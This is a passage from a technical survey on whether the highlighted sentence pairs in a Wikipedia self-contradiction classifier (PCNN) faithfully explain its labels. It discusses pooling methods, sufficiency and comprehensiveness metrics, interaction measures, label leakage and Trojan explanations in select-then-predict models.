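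**Top-K average pooling** takes the mean of the K highest scores. *Key Patches Are All You Need* (2024) applies it to patches of skin images. With K at 2, the bridge article gets (0.91 + 0.64)/2 = 0.775, of which the dates contribute 0.455 and the cars 0.32. The corrected article gets 0.475, just below the cut-off. The drawback is that low-scoring pairs can dilute a strong contradiction. With K at 10, one certain contradiction and nine pairs at 0.2 would average only 0.28.

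Averaging also solves PCNN's gradient problem, since the error reaches the scoring weights through every selected score. But the scores are then trained on the article labels, so training raises them for anything that predicts the label. If the word "disputed" were common in tagged articles, pairs containing it would get higher scores. Those scores would correctly show how much each pair contributed to the predicted label, but they would be poor measures of whether its sentences contradict each other.

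**Attention pooling** classifies a weighted sum of the instance vectors. Ilse and colleagues call the weights a proxy for instance scores. *Additive MIL* (Javed, Juyal and colleagues, 2022) gives several reasons to distrust this proxy. A weight has no sign, so healthy tissue that resembles cancer can get a large weight because it is evidence against cancer. Two regions with moderate weights may determine the diagnosis only in combination. The classifier is nonlinear, so a region with a small weight can still strongly affect the diagnosis. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) also makes this last point.

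*Rationalizing Text Matching* (Swanson, Yu and Lei, 2020) tested an attention model on natural language inference. Removing the attention weights below a small threshold lowered the model's accuracy from 82.1% to 76.3%. Each of these weights seemed negligible individually, but together they affected many of the labels.

**Additive pooling**, which Javed and colleagues propose, reverses two steps. Attention pooling adds the weighted vectors and then applies the classifier f, while additive pooling applies f to each weighted vector and then adds the results:

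- attention: f(α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + … + α_Kc_K)
- additive: f(α₁c₁) + f(α₂c₂) + … + f(α_Kc_K)

Each term in the second sum is one pair's positive or negative contribution to the total that the model converts into a probability. If f is linear and has no constant, the two formulas agree, which is why the two pairs in the bridge example could have separate contributions of 0.2 and 1.1.

Javed and colleagues prove that these contributions are proportional to Shapley values. In game theory, a player's Shapley value is the average amount they add to a team's result over all possible orders of joining. In a plain sum, an instance adds the same amount in every order. The result holds only if the attention weights stay fixed. In their model, softmax computes the weights over the whole bag, so removing an instance would change the other instances' weights.

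| Pooling | Number shown for a pair | Does it equal the pair's contribution? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Pair score | Yes for the top pair; the others contribute nothing |
| Top-K average | Pair score | Yes, once divided by K |
| Attention | Attention weight | No |
| Additive | Signed amount | Yes |
| PCNN (top-K selection, then attention) | Contradiction score | No |

Additive pooling does not seem to reduce accuracy. Javed and colleagues found it at least as good as attention pooling on three sets of tissue slides. Early, Cheung and colleagues (2023), in *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning*, replaced plain averaging of vectors with four other pooling methods, including additive pooling, on artificial web-traffic data. Mean accuracy rose from 85.0% to 87.4%. The best result, 94.0%, came from a variant that classifies each instance first and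 then scales the resulting score by the instance's attention weight. None of these experiments used sentence pairs.

A built-in explanation isn't always the best one, either. In *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning* (2022), methods that work on any multiple-instance model explained bag labels up to 30% more accurately than the models' own explanations.

### Inference scores that decide the verdict

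Some systems for checking text compute their verdict directly from sentence-level scores. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) tests whether a summary is consistent with its source document. It uses an existing inference model to compute an entailment score for each document sentence paired with each summary sentence. The simpler of its two versions takes the highest score for each summary sentence and averages these scores.

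In their example, the three sentences of a summary have best scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the summary gets their average, 0.67. The third sentence has no support in the document, and without it the summary would get 0.985. The inference model gets no further training, so its scores can't change.

The other version takes all the scores for each summary sentence, sorts them into 50 ranges and learns a weight for each range. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent summaries) was 74.4%, compared with 72.1% for the simpler version. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to interpret, because a low result can no longer be traced to one document sentence.

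SummaC relies on entailment because the source should support every sentence of a good summary. Sentences in an article don't have to support one another, so a detector of self-contradiction needs the contradiction score instead. When Laban and colleagues used only the contradiction score in the more complex version of SummaC, accuracy fell to 72.5%.

Schuster and colleagues tested SENTLI both ways on contracts, where the task is to decide whether a contract supports or contradicts a claim. In one setup, the answer comes from the sentence with the strongest score. In the other, the scores only select sentences, as in PCNN, and the answer comes from running SENTLI again on the claim together with the top entailing and top contradicting sentences. Without any training on contracts, the average F1 was 0.415 in the first setup and 0.528 in the second with five sentences of each kind.

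After training on contracts, the figures were 0.637 and 0.619, so the second reading no longer helped. It seems to have helped mainly when individual scores were unreliable. Unlike PCNN, SENTLI uses the same inference model to select sentences and to reach the verdict, and it takes the selected sentences as text input. Its selection scores therefore keep their meaning, but they still don't measure how much each sentence contributed to the verdict.

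Swanson and colleagues select pairs by optimal transport, a method for moving goods from a set of sources to a set of destinations at the lowest total cost. Here the sources are the sentences of one document, and the destinations are the sentences of another. A neural network sets the cost Cᵢⱼ of matching sentence i with sentence j. The method then chooses the amount Pᵢⱼ to send from i to j so as to minimize the sum of CᵢⱼPᵢⱼ over all pairs, with each sentence sending or receiving a fixed total.

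The best solution is sparse, needing at most n + m − 1 matches for documents of n and m sentences. For two documents of 40 sentences, that is at most 79 of the 1,600 possible pairs. Adding dummy sentences to absorb whatever is left unmatched reduces this to exactly k pairs, with no sentence in more than one pair. Top-K selection has no such limit, so a sentence that raises the score of every pair it belongs to could fill several of PCNN's ten places. To find contradictions within one article, the method would need low costs for conflicting pairs and a rule against matching a sentence with itself.

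The selection is also trainable. Swanson and colleagues add a small term that favors spreading the amounts out, which makes them change smoothly with the costs. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds the solution by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a table until they have the right totals. Each step is ordinary arithmetic, so the gradient reaches the network that sets the costs.

To rank documents by similarity, Swanson and colleagues used the total cost of the matching, so each pair contributed its cost times the amount matched. On news articles, six matched pairs were enough to put a correct document first for 96.6% of queries. A sparse form of attention reached 97.1% but used 330 pairs on average. For classification, they used the matching only to filter the sentence vectors before passing them to a small network. Here, a pair's cost affects which vectors reach the network but, like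 PCNN's contradiction score, does not measure how much the pair adds to the label.

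## What it would mean for a highlighted pair to be faithful

PCNN ranks sentence pairs by a score that may not match how much each pair affects the label. Whether highlighting the top pairs is misleading depends on what readers think the highlighting means.

### A true contradiction beside an unrelated label

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other.

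Among PCNN's correct results, Hsu and colleagues print a pair from the article on Athanasius II of Constantinople. One sentence reads "He supposedly served from 1450 to 1453", while another line gives his term as 1451 to 1453. A different model could label every article about Byzantine clergy "self-contradictory" and then display whichever pair a separate program scores highest. It would give this article the right label and could display the same two lines. The explanation would be plausible but unfaithful, because the label would stay the same even if an editor removed the contradiction by changing 1450 to 1451.

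A model that used only topic would have an accuracy of exactly 50%, because both versions of an article have the same topic. PCNN's accuracy was 63%, so it uses more than topic. But a reader who saw only the label and the pair could not tell which of the two models had produced them.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's ratings of explanations measure only plausibility, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these highlights, because they would trust the answers whose highlights looked sensible, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

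They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the computation it describes, so it will misrepresent some cases. In practice, we need to know which tasks and inputs it is accurate enough for. A pair model's highlights might be reliable for short articles with one obvious contradiction but unreliable for long articles.

### Four claims

A highlighted pair comes without a statement of how it relates to the label. A reader could reasonably take it to mean any of these:

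- **Input:** the model computed the label from this pair.
- **Sufficiency:** this pair alone would produce the same label.
- **Dependence:** without this pair, the label would change.
- **Rank:** a pair higher in the list had more influence than one below it.

The bridge article shows that the pair with the highest contradiction score can contribute less to the prediction than another pair. In the simplified linear version of the model, the dates added 0.2 to the total, the cars 1.1 and the constant 0.29, which gave a probability of 0.83. A reader shown only the pair with the highest contradiction score would see the dates but not the cars.

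The input claim is true but incomplete, because the predictor also received the cars. The sufficiency claim is also true. With the dates alone, the total is 0.49 and the probability is 0.62, still above the cut-off of 0.5. But the constant alone gives 0.57, so the model would return the same label with no pairs. The dependence claim is false, because the probability without the dates is 0.80. The rank claim is also false, because the cars are ranked lower but contribute more.

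### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Two of these claims have standard measures. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets for testing highlights, define them as follows. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted label for the full text x, and let r be the highlight. Then

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

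The label stays fixed in both formulas, even if the model would choose another one for the altered text. Sufficiency should be low, because a good highlight preserves the model's confidence on its own. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing a good highlight takes that confidence away. For the bridge article, treating each pair's contribution as fixed, the values are:

| Highlight | Probability with only the highlight | Probability without it | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
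|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Cars | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Both pairs | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.26 |

The pair about cars does better than the pair about dates on both measures, so it is the more faithful highlight, even though its sentences are compatible and would not persuade anyone that the article contradicts itself.

The formulas match the claims only loosely, because they measure changes in probability rather than changes of label. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.60 leaves the label unchanged, while a much smaller fall from 0.52 to 0.48 reverses it.

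Testing the rank claim requires a series of measurements. DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in order of importance and average the resulting drops in probability. With pairs, an evaluator could remove the top pair, then the top two, and so on. If the ranking reflects influence, the probability should fall faster than when the evaluator removes pairs in random order.

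Neither formula tests the input claim, which is about the path of the computation. A model can take a pair as input but give it an attention weight close to zero, so that the pair has almost no effect.

### Why the criteria disagree

Researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning directly, so they test faithfulness through proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because these proxies rely on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

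Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that two criteria can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their example is an artificial model with four input features, which can stand for the sentences of a very short article. Its score for the label is 20 when all four are present. Two possible highlights compare as follows:

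| Highlight | Score with only the highlight | Score without it | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences 2 and 3 | 7 | 5 | 13 | 15 |
| Sentences 3 and 4 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 19 |

Sentences 2 and 3 have better sufficiency, but sentences 3 and 4 have better comprehensiveness. The numbers are exact, so measuring more carefully would not remove the conflict.

Another criterion, infidelity, favors a third explanation. For explanations that give every feature an importance value, it measures how badly those values predict the effect of changing the input. Removing the four sentences one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1, so an explanation with exactly these values has an infidelity of zero, the best possible. But its two most important sentences, 1 and 2, have a sufficiency of 19 and a comprehensiveness of 14, which is worse than either pair in the table.

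Shanklin and colleagues argue that accuracy can only be judged against a definite claim, and a highlight does not specify one. A reader could take it to mean that the selected text is enough for the prediction, or that the prediction depends on that text. Shanklin and colleagues break each of these criteria into three components, which are easy to see with the two bridge sentences about 1931 and 1934.

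The first component is the set of comparisons, meaning the altered inputs on which the evaluator runs the model. The evaluator could delete both sentences, delete everything else, or change 1934 to an earlier year. The second is the assessment, which determines what response counts in the explanation's favor, such as a fall in the probability or a change in either direction. The last is aggregation, which combines the results of several comparisons. Suppose the evaluator tries three earlier years, and the probability falls by 0.30, 0.28 and 0.02. The average fall is 0.20, which suggests that the conflict matters to the model. A stricter evaluator might count only the smallest fall, 0.02, and conclude that the model's response is unreliable.

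Eight published criteria fit this scheme, and Shanklin and colleagues conclude that all eight measure accuracy against the model's behavior and differ only in the claim they test. That conclusion partly follows from their choice of criteria. The scheme admits only tests that compare the model's scores on different inputs, so it leaves out the input claim. Someone who thinks an explanation must describe the internal computation would also disagree with the standard. Within these limits, the argument is convincing, and it explains why neither sufficiency nor comprehensiveness can be the general measure of faithfulness.

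In their paper on social attribution, Jacovi and Goldberg called the faithfulness requirement "vague and incomplete." To complete it, they consider what people take a highlight to mean. A reader may see it as a summary, selected before the decision and containing what the decision required, or as evidence, selected to support a decision that the model reached from the whole text. In their view, designers should work out which interpretation readers will assume and build the model so that it is true.

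Shanklin and colleagues agree that the claim matters and ask what would justify choosing it. They study the notices that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, where regulations and the purpose of the notice help determine what "principal reasons" should mean. No such rules apply to a highlighted pair on Wikipedia, so the choice of claim must depend on how the pair is used. A contributor disputing a label needs the dependence claim, a developer needs the input claim, and an editor often needs neither.

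### Two sentences acting together

A contradiction is a relation between sentences, which most highlights are not designed to represent. *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2023) points out that highlights mostly mark individual words or combinations of neighboring words, while natural language inference and fact-checking require comparing separate parts of the input. Highlights that give each part its own importance also assume that the parts contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption in much of the research without endorsing it. It fails for a contradiction, because neither sentence is a problem without the other.

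Shanklin and colleagues give an example from lending. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Two other factors independently raise it by 3 and 2.5. Splitting the joint effect equally gives 2 to each interacting factor, so a notice with room for two reasons would list the other two factors. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, more than any other single correction. Similarly, a method that scores sentences separately could rank both halves of a decisive contradiction below two less important sentences.

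The second-order difference measures the interaction directly. Write v(i, j) for the model's output when sentences i and j are both present, v(i) and v(j) for the output with only one of them, and v(neither) for the output without either. Then

interaction = v(i, j) − v(i) − v(j) + v(neither)

The interaction between features i and j is the effect of adding i when j is present, v(i, j) − v(j), minus the effect of adding i when j is absent, v(i) − v(neither). Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal explain in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) that the result is zero if the features don't interact, because adding one then has the same effect whether or not the other is present.

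Let i be the sentence with "supposedly" from the Athanasius article and j the line with the other dates. Four invented models could respond to them like this:

| What the model responds to | v(i, j) | v(i) | v(j) | v(neither) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two sentences together | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Sentence i alone | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Either sentence | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | −0.70 |
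| Sentence i, unless j is present | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.70 |

For the first model, the interaction is 0.90 − 0.20 − 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.70. Removing either sentence removes the whole effect, as it should if the model is responding to a conflict. For the second, the interaction is 0.90 − 0.90 − 0.20 + 0.20 = 0. This model might be responding to the word "supposedly", regardless of what sentence j contains. The same pair would be highlighted for both models, and removing it would lower the probability by 0.70 in both, so comprehensiveness cannot distinguish a model that compares the sentences from one that ignores one of them.

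The last two rows have the same interaction for opposite reasons. In one row, i and j can replace each other, and in the other, j cancels the effect of i. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, tested whether methods could distinguish these situations in artificial data. Interaction values alone could never distinguish them. Labels that also used the effects of a feature alone, of the feature in context and of the remaining features were right about three times in four. The experiments used tabular data rather than text, but the four outputs in the table above separate the cases in the same way.

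Interaction also differs from joint effect, v(i, j) − v(neither). *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) illustrates the difference with the words "bad" and "awful" in a film review. Together the words make the predicted sentiment more negative, but by less than the sum of their separate effects, so the interaction is positive. Reporting the interaction as the words' contribution would suggest that they made the predicted sentiment more positive. A faithful account of a sentence pair needs both the interaction and the joint effect.

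The scale also affects the result. If two sentences each add 2 to a total that starts at 0, they don't interact in the total. But the sigmoid function converts 0, 2 and 4 into probabilities of 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98, which gives an interaction of −0.28. Tsang and colleagues avoid this by using the model's output before it is converted into a probability.

The evaluator must also decide what "absent" means in the formula. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list three common choices. For a sentence, the evaluator could replace it with a fixed blank, average the classifier's output over random replacements from other articles, or average it over sentences that would be likely in that context. The result can also depend on the rest of the article. Tsang and colleagues measure each interaction once with the other features present and once with them blanked out, then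 average the two.

Even a strong interaction doesn't prove that the model responds to a conflict. It might raise the probability whenever two sentences both give a term of office, whether or not the dates agree. Correcting 1450 to 1451 would distinguish the two cases, because the probability should fall if the model detects the contradiction but will stay at 0.90 if it responds only to the presence of two terms.

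### Many contradictions in one article

Suppose an article contains a dozen unrelated contradictions, and any one of them is enough for the model to label the article "self-contradictory". The displayed pair then has high sufficiency but near-zero comprehensiveness, because the other contradictions keep the probability high when the pair is removed. The interaction between the pair's two sentences may also be near zero when the rest of the article is present, but large when the rest is blanked out.

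This highlight is only partly unfaithful, since the dependence claim is false but the sufficiency claim is true. DeYoung and colleagues allow for such cases, because they expect a highlight to be sufficient but not necessarily to contain all the evidence. To test dependence, an evaluator would have to remove all twelve contradictions together, because removing them one at a time would suggest that none of them matters. If the editor repairs just the displayed pair, the label will not change.

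### One false sentence in most of the pairs

A single wrong date can make one sentence contradict many others, which Hsu and colleagues consider unlikely as part of their defence of a moderate K. If a longer article on the bridge gives 1934 as the start of construction, that sentence conflicts with every sentence about something that happened to the bridge before then, such as its opening in 1931, the first tram in 1932 or a flood that damaged the deck in 1933.

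Suppose eight of the ten selected pairs contain the false sentence, each with a different partner. Each of the eight adds 0.4 to the total, the other two add nothing, and the constant is −1.2, so the total is 2.0 and the probability is 0.88. Suppose also that any pairs that replace deleted ones add nothing.

The effect of removing the top pair now depends on how it is removed. Withholding the pair's vector from the predictor lowers the probability only to 0.83, because the other seven conflicts remain. Deleting the pair's two sentences from the article lowers it to 0.23, because one of them is the false sentence and all eight conflicts disappear with it. The pair's comprehensiveness is therefore 0.05 by the first method and 0.65 by the second. The larger figure mostly measures the influence of the false sentence, and the other sentence in the pair has almost no effect on it.

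A list is a poor way to present ten pairs that share a sentence. Grouping the pairs under that sentence would describe the model's input more clearly and suggest to an editor which sentence to check first. This would not prove the sentence false, since a harmless sentence with a word such as "disputed" could produce the same pattern. Measuring the interaction within each pair would help distinguish the two cases.

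### A verdict of "no contradiction"

An article is free of contradiction only if every pair of its sentences is consistent, so no single pair can justify the label "no contradiction". Hsu and colleagues nevertheless use displayed pairs to explain why PCNN labeled two articles consistent when both had carried the self-contradictory tag. For the article on the Cambodian embassy in Washington, they say PCNN treated a sentence about the ambassador as consistent with one about the embassy. Even if it did, that would leave every other pair unexplained, and an article of 40 sentences has 779 others.

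Sufficiency and comprehensiveness don't help much when the predicted label is "no contradiction". Two harmless sentences on their own will probably get that label, so almost any harmless pair has good sufficiency. Removing them will usually change little, so comprehensiveness is near zero. A contradictory pair would be an even stranger explanation. If the model responds to the conflict, removing the pair raises the probability of "no contradiction", and comprehensiveness becomes negative.

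Jacovi and Goldberg describe a related situation in which a model chooses one class by default because it finds no sign of the others. The reason for the label is then something absent from the text, which a highlight cannot mark. ERASER drops one such class, "not enough information", from its version of the fact-checking dataset FEVER and keeps only the claims that sources support or refute.

A model that uses maximum pooling can still explain a negative verdict by reporting the highest score among all the pairs. With a threshold of 0.7, it would label the corrected five-sentence bridge article consistent because the highest of the ten pair scores was 0.64. Showing the pair about cars with that score would be faithful, provided the display made clear that this was the highest score and that it fell below the threshold for a contradiction. The same display would not explain PCNN's verdict,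 because PCNN does not compute its label from the pair scores.

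## Does passing on only the selected pairs guarantee faithfulness?

Some researchers argue that select-then-predict models need no tests of faithfulness. The predictor in these models receives only what the selector passes on, and they say this structure guarantees a faithful highlight. The 2016 model by Lei and colleagues works this way and trains both parts together. FRESH, which Jain and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains the selector first and the predictor afterwards. PCNN has the same structure but selects sentence pairs instead of words.

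Brinner and Zarrieß put the argument in half a sentence: the classifier uses only the selection, "thus ensuring that the selected words were responsible for the classification". The usual name for such highlights is "faithful by construction". Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Text outside the selection never reaches the predictor.
2. The reader sees everything the predictor receives.
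3. The predictor determines the label, and the selector does not.
4. The predictor uses the text as a reader would.

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, the literature accepts a highlight as faithful if it was provably the predictor's only input. That establishes premise 1 at most, but a contributor who disputes a label by attacking the highlighted pair relies on all four premises.

### Text outside the selection

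Because Sentence-BERT encodes sentences separately, the vector of a pair in PCNN depends only on its two sentences. If one network processed the whole article before producing the vectors, each vector could carry information from every other sentence. For example, the vector for the sentence about cars on the bridge could encode that the article gives impossible dates, and that information would remain even after the dates were discarded.

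To catch contradictions between paragraphs, Hsu and colleagues suggest encoding the article with a transformer built for long documents. Such a model might find two different birthplaces given pages apart. The drawback is that the selected vectors would no longer come only from the selected sentences.

Even with separate encoding, unselected pairs affect the label because they help determine which pairs are selected. In the bridge article, the sentence "The builders needed four years to finish it" is in neither selected pair. If an editor changed it to "The builders finished it in 1929", it would conflict with the sentence about construction beginning in 1934, and those two sentences could replace the selected pair about cars.

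*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) gives an example in which the selector's choice alone reveals the label. The input is two numbers, each 0 or 1, and the label is their sum. The selector passes on the first number if both are 1, the second if exactly one of them is 1, and nothing if both are 0. The predictor never receives more than one number, but it can always give the right sum because it can tell which number, if any, was passed on.

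They call this leakage and prove that a selector avoids it only if the probability of each selection depends on the selected values alone. Top-K selection cannot meet this condition, since a pair gets into the top K only because other pairs scored lower.

In PCNN, the leaked information is fairly harmless. The selection reveals that no other pair scored higher than these ten, and the predictor can use this because each pair's vector contains everything needed to compute its score. If even the top ten pairs have low scores, the article is probably consistent. A reader could draw the same conclusion if the display gave the scores and explained the ranking, but not from the sentences alone.

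### Ten pairs in the model, one on display

PCNN's predictor receives ten pairs, but Hsu and colleagues print only one for each article in their case study.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) recommends checking select-then-predict models by running the model again on the selection alone and seeing whether the output stays the same. According to its published equations, PCNN always passes this check if the selection is the full set of ten pairs. If we delete every sentence outside those pairs and leave the rest in their paragraphs, the remaining pairs keep their scores and the same ten still rank highest, so the predictor receives the same vectors and returns the same probability.

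This guarantee holds however training turns out, but it doesn't cover the one pair shown, which might produce a different label on its own.

The guarantee can also be rather weak. Ten pairs contain between 5 and 20 different sentences, and 20 sentences are half of a 40-sentence article. Learning that half of an article is enough to produce the label is not very informative. If an article has only ten scored pairs, the selection excludes none of them.

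A model that bases its label on one short piece of text can show the reader all the text it used. In *Why do you think that?*, Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020) built such a model for checking claims against a document. It runs BERT on the claim with each sentence separately and takes the label from the sentence that gives the most confident prediction. On FEVER, its accuracy was 90.1%, against 90.2% for a BERT model that read the whole document. On film reviews, its accuracy was 60.6%, against 90.1% for the whole-document model. Glockner and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to reviews often containing evidence for both labels.

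Self-contradiction looks more like the first case, because a single pair of sentences can show that a document contradicts itself. But PCNN did worse with K = 1, and a reader shown all ten pairs would have to find the one contradiction among the harmless pairs.

### When the selector determines the label

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a failure they call the dominant selector, in which the selector determines the label from one piece of text and passes on another. In their invented example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short. Suppose the word "Iran" strongly predicts a negative label in the training data, and the selector has learned to imitate highlights made by people, who would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. The selector can then classify the review as negative because of "Iran" but pass on "disappointed".

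The predictor learns to associate "disappointed" with a negative label because, in training, it received the word only when the selector had already chosen that label. The word is then as good a signal as "Iran". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would reverse the label, but the highlight does not show this.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examined an extreme case in which a model called L2X classified images of handwritten digits. Its selector passed only one of each image's 784 pixels to its predictor, which still classified 96.0% of the digits correctly. A model that used the whole image classified 97.8% correctly.

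A selector can reveal which digit an image shows by its choice of a single pixel, even though the pixel itself contains almost no information about the digit. The selector recognizes the digit from the full image and highlights a pixel that stands for it, and the predictor learns which pixel stands for which digit. When Jethani and colleagues gave the same pixels to a predictor trained separately on random parts of images, its accuracy was 11.4%, about chance for ten digits. But this test can miss such codes too. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes explanations that encode the label and still score well on it.

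Jethani and colleagues prove that this result extends beyond one training run. The best solution for a jointly trained pair of models selects at most one feature if the input determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalizes every selected feature.

They also prove that the best joint solution omits features that only determine which other features matter. Their medical example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. An abnormal value means a doctor should look at images of the heart, while a normal one may make a chest X-ray more useful. A selector could use the troponin value to choose the appropriate image and then pass on only the image, even though the value mattered for every patient. In artificial data with one such feature, three jointly trained selectors included it in only 24% to 62% of cases.

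A contradiction detector could fail in the same way. An article might have one sentence about a ship sinking in the Pacific and another about a ship with the same name sinking in the Atlantic. Whether they contradict each other may depend on a third sentence, which mentions that two ships had that name. A selector that read the whole article could use the third sentence to decide whether to pass on the other two, and the reader would never see that third sentence.

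PCNN is largely protected from this because a pair's score cannot depend on a third sentence. If "Iran" and "disappointed" were in different sentences, "Iran" could not cause a scorer of this kind to select a pair that contained "disappointed" but not "Iran". If they were in the same sentence, the highlight would show both words, although a reader might still pick the wrong one as the reason.

Fixing K gives much less protection. There are about 1.6 trillion ways to choose ten pairs out of 80, and only two are needed to encode two labels.

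### Correlations that selection creates

Selection can mislead the predictor even when the selector and predictor haven't learned a code. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, show that selection can make irrelevant text predictive. Suppose periods are equally common in positive and negative reviews, but the selector happens to pass them on more often from positive ones. In the texts that reach the predictor, a period is then evidence of a positive review. The predictor learns this association, and joint training rewards the selector for continuing to favor periods from positive reviews.

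To test the idea, Liu and colleagues trained a selector to pick about 10% of each beer review, with no reward for helping the predictor. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A classifier trained on full reviews was only about 58% accurate on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little real information about the label.

In this experiment, the predictor did much worse on new reviews, as one would expect if it had memorized the training fragments. The experiment shows that high training accuracy doesn't prove that a highlight is meaningful, but it doesn't show that selection caused the correlation.

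The bridge article shows the effect more clearly. With K = 2, the pair "It carries cars between the two halves of the town" and "The builders needed four years to finish it" is selected only after an editor has corrected the impossible date. Both versions of the article contain these sentences, so their presence is not evidence for either label. But the predictor receives them together only from the consistent version, and it could learn to treat similar pairs as a sign of consistency. This can happen even without training the selector, because the number of selected pairs is fixed.

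### Trojan explanations

A predictor may also use the selected text in a way no reader would guess. Jacovi and Goldberg call such a selection a Trojan explanation. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) gives an example in which the selector passes on the first word of a text for one label and the last word for the other, so the predictor needs only the word's position. The selector could also pass on a comma for one label and a period for the other.

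Jacovi and Goldberg also count labels assigned by default as Trojan explanations. PCNN may produce such an explanation whenever it labels an article consistent because none of the ten selected pairs looks contradictory.

Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether existing models leave room for such codes. They trained a network to guess a model's label from the mask, which records only the positions of the highlighted words and not the words themselves. These are some of its accuracies, in percent:

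| Dataset | Chance | Model of Lei and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 50.0 | 69.1 | 54.2 |
| Elec (product reviews) | 50.0 | 60.8 | 58.4 |
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 52.2 |
| AG News (four topics) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 35.4 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 33.3 | 33.5 | 38.9 |

In a second experiment, another network received only the length of the highlight and counts of capital letters and various punctuation marks. On IMDB, it predicted 57.8% of the labels correctly from the highlights of Lei and colleagues' model and 52.5% from those of FRESH, compared with 51.2% when the counts came from the full text. On AG News, it predicted 46.8% correctly from the highlights of Lei and colleagues' model, 43.3% from those of FRESH, and 41.4% from the full-text counts.

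Some of these gains are large and others are close to zero. None of them shows that a predictor used the mask or the punctuation, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge. For example, if reviewers tend to put their complaints at the end, a selector that correctly picks out complaints will produce a mask that predicts the label, whether or not the predictor uses it. Chance is also an easy baseline to beat if a model gives one label more often than the others. Moving the same highlighted words to different positions would be a more direct test, because a predictor that relied on position would change its label.

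A code based on positions or counts would be difficult in PCNN. According to its equations, the predictor receives no information about where a sentence stood in the article, and the number of pairs is always ten unless the article is very short. The predictor could still rely on wording, responding to a word such as "disputed" instead of the conflict.

### A frozen scorer and a fine-tuned one

How many of these failures can affect a model like PCNN depends on how it is trained. We can compare three versions. The first trains the scorer on SNLI and MNLI, then freezes both the scorer and the encoder. The second, PCNN as published, starts with the same training but then fine-tunes the encoder on article labels. The third has an encoder that reads the whole article and a selector that is rewarded during training for correct labels.

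| Possible failure | Frozen scorer | PCNN as published | Whole-article encoder, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected vectors carry unselected text | No | No | Yes |
| The selector learns to encode the label | No | Unlikely | Yes |
| An undisplayed sentence steers the selection | Only through competition for places | Only through competition for places | Yes |
| Selection makes harmless pairs predictive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
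| The predictor relies on incidental wording | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A frozen scorer has never been trained on article labels, so it cannot have learned to signal them. Jacovi and Goldberg write that a highlight could serve as an honest summary of the evidence only if the selector had no access to the final task, and that no model at the time met this condition. A frozen contradiction scorer comes close to meeting it, although it did learn a related task, which is what makes it useful here.

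Fine-tuning removes part of this advantage, because the scores can drift as the encoder changes. Words that predict the tag may then raise a pair's rank even if its sentences agree. The model is still unlikely to learn to encode the tag in its choice of pairs, because the published equations don't reward selecting one pair over another.

Freezing the scorer does not prevent the problems in the last two rows, because the predictor still learns from article labels and can exploit any regularity in the ten pairs it receives.

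### Repairs and their costs

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a third network, trained to predict the label from the leftover text. The selector receives a penalty of max(0, L₁ − L₂ + h), where L₁ is the predictor's error on the selection, L₂ is the third network's error on the leftover text and h is a chosen margin. The penalty is zero once the leftover text is clearly less informative than the selection. A selector that passes on only the first or last word receives a large penalty because all the evidence remains in the leftover text.

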